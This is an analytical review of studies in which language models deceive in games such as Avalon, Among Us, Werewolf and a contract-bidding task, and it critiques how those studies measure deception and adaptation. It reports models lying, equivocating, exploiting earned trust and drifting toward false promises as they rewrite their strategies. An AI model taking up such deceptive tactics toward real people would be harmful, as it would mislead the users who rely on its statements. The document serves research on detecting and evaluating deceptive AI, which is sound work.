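Whether a language model learns to recognise a deceiver's habits depends on what it retains from one game to the next. Researchers give the model a prompt containing the rules, its role and what has happened so far, and it writes the next statement or move. Its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, usually stay fixed. But the prompt grows as the game goes on, so a statement from round 1 can lead the model to treat another player as a possible deceiver in round 3.

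A prompted model therefore isn't a script, since nobody wrote its rule by hand, but it doesn't learn the way a co-trained adversary does either. It is closer to StratFormer, the poker program that changes its play during a match while its weights stay the same. If the experimenters clear the text after each game, every game starts with the same opponent, so a lie that works 60% of the time in the first game will still work 60% of the time in the five-hundredth.

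| Opponent | What can change during a game | What carries over to the next game |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based bot | Its moves, as its written rule dictates | Nothing |
| Prompted model without memory | Its replies, as the conversation grows | Nothing |
| Prompted model with memory | Its replies, as the conversation grows | Notes on earlier games, or instructions the model has rewritten |
| Model trained during the study | Its replies, as the conversation grows | New weights |

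### Bots that ignore the conversation

In the five-player version of Avalon, a game of hidden roles, three players are good and two are evil. A leader proposes a team for a mission, and everyone discusses the proposal and votes on it. If the team is approved, its members secretly choose whether to pass or fail the mission, which fails if any of them chooses to fail it. Evil wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, an evil player called the Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil.

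In *AvalonBench*, Light, Cai and colleagues (2023) put GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 into games of Avalon with rule-based bots. A bot on the good side listed the role assignments consistent with the mission results and supported the team most likely to contain no evil player. It ignored votes and conversation. A language model wrote the bots' lines in the discussion but did not influence their decisions.

| Assassin | Games | Won by failing missions | Won by picking out Merlin | All wins |
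|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based bot | 1,000 | 42.7% | 19.1% | 61.8% |
| GPT-3.5, no discussion | 30 | 20.0% | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5, with discussion | 30 | 0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama 2 (7B), with discussion | 10 | 0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

With discussion, all 20 of GPT-3.5's wins came from identifying Merlin, and no spoken lie could have changed a bot's vote. Light and colleagues suspect that language models give away their roles when they talk, and a language model was speaking for Merlin, so the score mostly reflects how well GPT-3.5 noticed these clues rather than its skill at deception. These bots can be deceived only through the missions. They break ties in favour of teams that have succeeded before, so an evil player could let an early mission succeed and exploit that rule in every game.

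### Single games between prompted models

When GPT-3.5 played all five roles, the evil side won 83.3% of 60 games, even though evil players often revealed themselves in discussion, against their instructions. The evil side probably won more because the good players were weak than because the evil players were skilled. In the games with bots, GPT-3.5 as a good player identified the other players' sides with 76% accuracy, slightly better than the bot it replaced. But it won only 22.2% of its games, compared with the bot's 38.2%.

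The imbalance in these older models may persist in newer ones. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the game Among Us, in which impostors try to eliminate a crew without the crew voting them out. It cites earlier findings that models built for reasoning are often good at deceiving but worse at detecting deception. If so, a model that succeeds in deceiving a copy of itself may do so because the copy is poor at detecting deception.

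*Lies We Can See* (2026), which moves Among Us into a three-dimensional world, reports that Milkowski and Weninger found that models in the text version mostly equivocate instead of lying outright, so a count of false statements would miss much of this behavior. *WOLF* (2025), a benchmark based on the hidden-role game Werewolf, has both the speaker and the other players label each statement, which helps to separate attempts to deceive from their success.

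### Players that remember earlier games

Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, ran 188 games of Avalon between copies of GPT-5.1. In 60 of them the players had no memory of earlier games, and in another 60, with the same range of player numbers, they did. The detailed results on reputation come from a separate series of 50 games between the same five named players. After each game, the players learned everyone's role and wrote notes on themselves and one another, which they received before later games.

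This deceiver did meet opponents that remembered its earlier games, and those memories affected play. Players referred to past games 105 times in discussion. After game 20, the two players with the best reputations joined approved teams 46% more often than the two with the worst.

But reputation was a poor guide to whom to trust. The program assigned roles at random for each game, so loyalty in one game was no evidence of loyalty in the next. A good reputation was probably partly luck, since the notes called one player, Bob, "straightforward" 27 times when his role had been good and never when it had been evil. A player that drew good roles early could build trust and exploit it after drawing an evil role. By game 35, Bob was warning that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

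The reputation results show that memory changed whom the players chose, but not that it made deception harder. Testing whether it did would require tracking evil's win rate over the series or comparing it between the two sets of 60 games.

Ellawela also varied how long the model reasoned before acting. Evil players let early missions succeed in 9 of 12 games at medium or high reasoning effort. At low effort, they did so in none of the 6 games in the same set and in 27 of the 76 other five-player games. More reasoning may encourage patient deception, but the sample is small, and the counts don't measure whether patience helped evil win.

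*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) gives memory a clearer purpose by using it to track players' honesty rather than the roles they were assigned. In its sustainability game, agents running on gpt-5-mini can declare what they plan to do. The experimenters can separately add permission to lie and a summary of how often each neighbour's past declarations matched its actions.

### A bidder that rewrites its strategy

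*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026) reports that agents drift towards deception when they revise their strategies to win, and that deceptive strategies transfer better than honest ones. Two models bid for a contract, and GPT-4o plays the client who chooses between them. In one scenario, the client has $5,000 and 14 days. One bidder needs 21 days, and the other needs $6,500, so each has a reason to lie. GPT-4o also acts as an auditor, comparing the bidders' claims with their true profiles.

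A bidder evolves by going through a five-round session, reflecting on the result, and rewriting its own instructions. Only one of the two bidders evolves, and it does so once, with no change to its weights. The client, the intended target of the lies, doesn't evolve and never learns whether the winner's promises were true.

"Transfer" in this study means that a strategy developed in one scenario worked in nine others, not that it worked against new kinds of client. The deceiver never faced a client that had seen its earlier bids or trained against it.

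The table shows the results when the instructions didn't mention deception.

| Bidder | Wins before | Wins after | Turns with a lie, before | Turns with a lie, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

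Wins and lies rose for every model, but the "before" figures are hard to trust. They are identical to the figures from a separate experiment in which each bidder made a single pitch. In that experiment, the two bidders' win rates add up to 12% at most, although the client is instructed to name a winner. If the client always chose someone, an evenly matched bidder would win half the time, and none of the evolved bidders in the table won that often.

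The figures on lying have a similar problem. When a bidder speaks only once, the share of turns with a lie must equal the share of bids with a lie, but the paper reports 52% and 88% for Qwen. The models lied in at least 84% of bids before they evolved, so that share had little room to rise.

The evidence on transfer is also weaker than the headline claim. Qwen won in all nine new scenarios after guidance to deceive and in 67% of them after guidance to be honest, a difference of about three scenarios. The guidance to be honest also didn't produce honest bidders, so the experiment compares strategies that all involve lying. After that guidance, the auditor counted more than five deceptive claims per session from Gemini and Kimi, compared with about 3.7 after evolution with no guidance.

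Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In game theory, this is a strategy that a few players using a different one can't displace once nearly everyone has adopted it. A single rewrite by one bidder isn't enough to show that deception is stable in this sense.

The study gives some reason to think that false promises can win over a client who has no way to check them. Human experts agreed with GPT-4o's choice of winner in 96% of 50 sampled sessions, so the client's judgement wasn't obviously odd. But a client who later saw the missed deadlines might stop believing the same promises.

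### Self-play and fixed opponents

Changing a model's weights makes its adaptation more lasting. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained several models, including Qwen3-4B-Base, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (the three-card game described earlier) and a negotiation game. They mainly wanted to improve the models' general reasoning. In self-play, both players share the same weights, so every improvement also strengthens the opponent.

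The two sides may not have equal chances, so the method judges each result against what that role usually earns:

advantage = result − running average for that role in that game

If a role averages −0.2, a draw worth 0 counts as +0.2 and makes the moves that led to it more likely. Without this adjustment for the role's average, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning.

The researchers also trained models against fixed opponents. The table compares one of these with the self-play model.

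| Training step | Model trained against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite: wins against it | Self-play model: wins against its own version from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate against Gemini as exploitation of a static opponent and the steady 50% as continued learning. The win rates can't establish either interpretation. Ordinary improvement would also raise the win rate against Gemini, and *Territory Paint Wars* showed that a steady 50% against a training partner is weak evidence of learning.

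Their tests on other games and reasoning problems are better evidence. Models that trained against Gemini or Mistral-Small-3 improved and then levelled off, while those trained through self-play kept improving. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) also found self-play more effective than training against weak or strong opponents, in tests of the resulting agents against four opponents. It gives a different explanation, which is that the agent won only 5.4% of its games against the strongest search program and so produced few good moves to learn from.

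Neither result is mainly about deception. The closest test of deception in *SPIRAL* is Truth and Deception, a game in which one player tries to make the other choose a false statement over a true one. The models hadn't trained on this game, and they played it against Gemini-2.0-Flash.

| Model | Win rate in Truth and Deception |
|---|---|
| Base model, no self-play | 49.6% |
| Instruction-tuned model, no self-play | 75.5% |
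| Trained by self-play on tic-tac-toe only | 79.9% |
| Trained by self-play on Kuhn poker only | 81.6% |
| Trained by self-play on negotiation only | 82.8% |
| Trained by self-play on all three games | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement from 49.6% to 84.0% probably came from following the rules and playing coherently, rather than from deceptive skill transferring to a new game and a new opponent. Training on tic-tac-toe alone, which involves no bluffing, hidden information or persuasion, produced most of the gain, and an instruction-tuned model did nearly as well without any self-play. The test also used a fixed opponent, Gemini, so it can't show what would happen once Gemini had trained against the finished model.

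In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train Qwen3-4B on three games and tested it on three harder ones. They report an improvement of up to 28.7%. In competitive games, their test opponents used either search or an equilibrium policy, but an equilibrium opponent can fail to expose the weakness that matters for deception.

In Kuhn poker, an equilibrium opponent holding the Queen calls a bet one time in three. The first player earns the same against this opponent whether it bluffs with every Jack or with a third of them. Other opponents could exploit constant bluffing, but this one never does. A good score against it would therefore show that the model avoids outright blunders, but not that it bluffs at a safe rate.

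### Impostors that train against the crew

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to testing a deceiver properly. They used a version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor, all running on RWKV, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. After each message in a discussion, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for, and adds up the probabilities they give to the real impostor:

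reward for a crewmate's message = total after the message − total before it

The impostor's reward has the opposite sign. Suppose three crewmates put the probability that the impostor is guilty at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. If the impostor accuses someone else and the total falls to 0.9, it receives a reward of 0.3 for the message.

The researchers trained crewmates and impostors in turn, each against earlier versions of the other. At each stage, they measured how well the current crewmates did against an impostor trained to beat them, and how well the current impostor did against crewmates trained to beat it. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the run.

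Sarkar and colleagues present this as evidence that the crewmates, the side the impostor tries to deceive, are robust. The result is also moderately favorable to the impostors, who still won nearly half their games against crews trained to catch them. But that win rate depends on how good the crews were. Every player used the same small model and much the same training method, so a stronger model might find a weakness that none of them did.

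In some runs, the crewmates learned to stay silent in discussions, so that only the impostor spoke, and then to vote for whoever had spoken. This won almost every game in the first stage but would have failed against an impostor that knew to keep quiet, which is why it matters that the impostor could adapt. The researchers prevented this strategy by freezing one crewmate's policy, so that the whole crew couldn't adopt the same secret convention. Crewmates also learned to lie, inventing evidence against the real impostor.

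Other projects begin with examples of competent play. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) first trained a Werewolf model to imitate 331 games that 17 expert players had annotated, then improved it through games with randomly assigned roles. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a live contest between language-model agents. One team trained its agent on 300 examples generated by hand-written rules, then tried self-play. Self-play made the agent worse, partly because the language model leaked role information that distorted the training signal, so the team entered the version that imitated the rules.

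### Why a new model name is a weak test

*GameSmith* (2026) notes that earlier self-play projects trained on between one and six hand-written games, and that their researchers regard the supply of games as the bottleneck. That may help explain why "held-out" in this research so often means a new game rather than a new opponent. A model with a different name, the obvious choice for a held-out opponent, can differ from the training opponent much less than its name suggests.

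Developers often train different models on much of the same public text, including advice on playing these games. They also use similar methods to make the models helpful and agreeable, and sometimes train one model on another's output. In an experiment, the models usually receive the same prompt as well. A lie that exploits one model's tendency to accept confident, detailed answers may therefore work on many others. Gemini-2.0-Flash and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite are an extreme case because they belong to the same family.

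Statisticians have a simple formula for how much such overlap weakens the evidence. If n opponents' responses to a trick have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent opponents:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones if their correlation is 0.8, and about 3.6 if it is 0.2. Nobody has established the correlation for deception games, and it probably varies from one trick to another.

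The bidding experiment hints that models share habits. Its six models came from six companies, yet before evolution each lied in between 84% and 94% of its bids when the instructions didn't mention deception. The shared prompt and the built-in conflict between the bidder's profile and the client's needs may explain much of this similarity, but many held-out tests would have both features too. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) studies a related question in Chinese Werewolf, looking for signs of a player's role that remain after adjusting for the text's length and which model wrote it.

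An opponent that makes decisions differently would test a deceiver better than another chatbot with the same prompt. Even the old Avalon bot would be useful for testing a deceiver that relies on persuasion. It plays crudely, but it judges teams by the results of their missions, so persuasion doesn't affect it.
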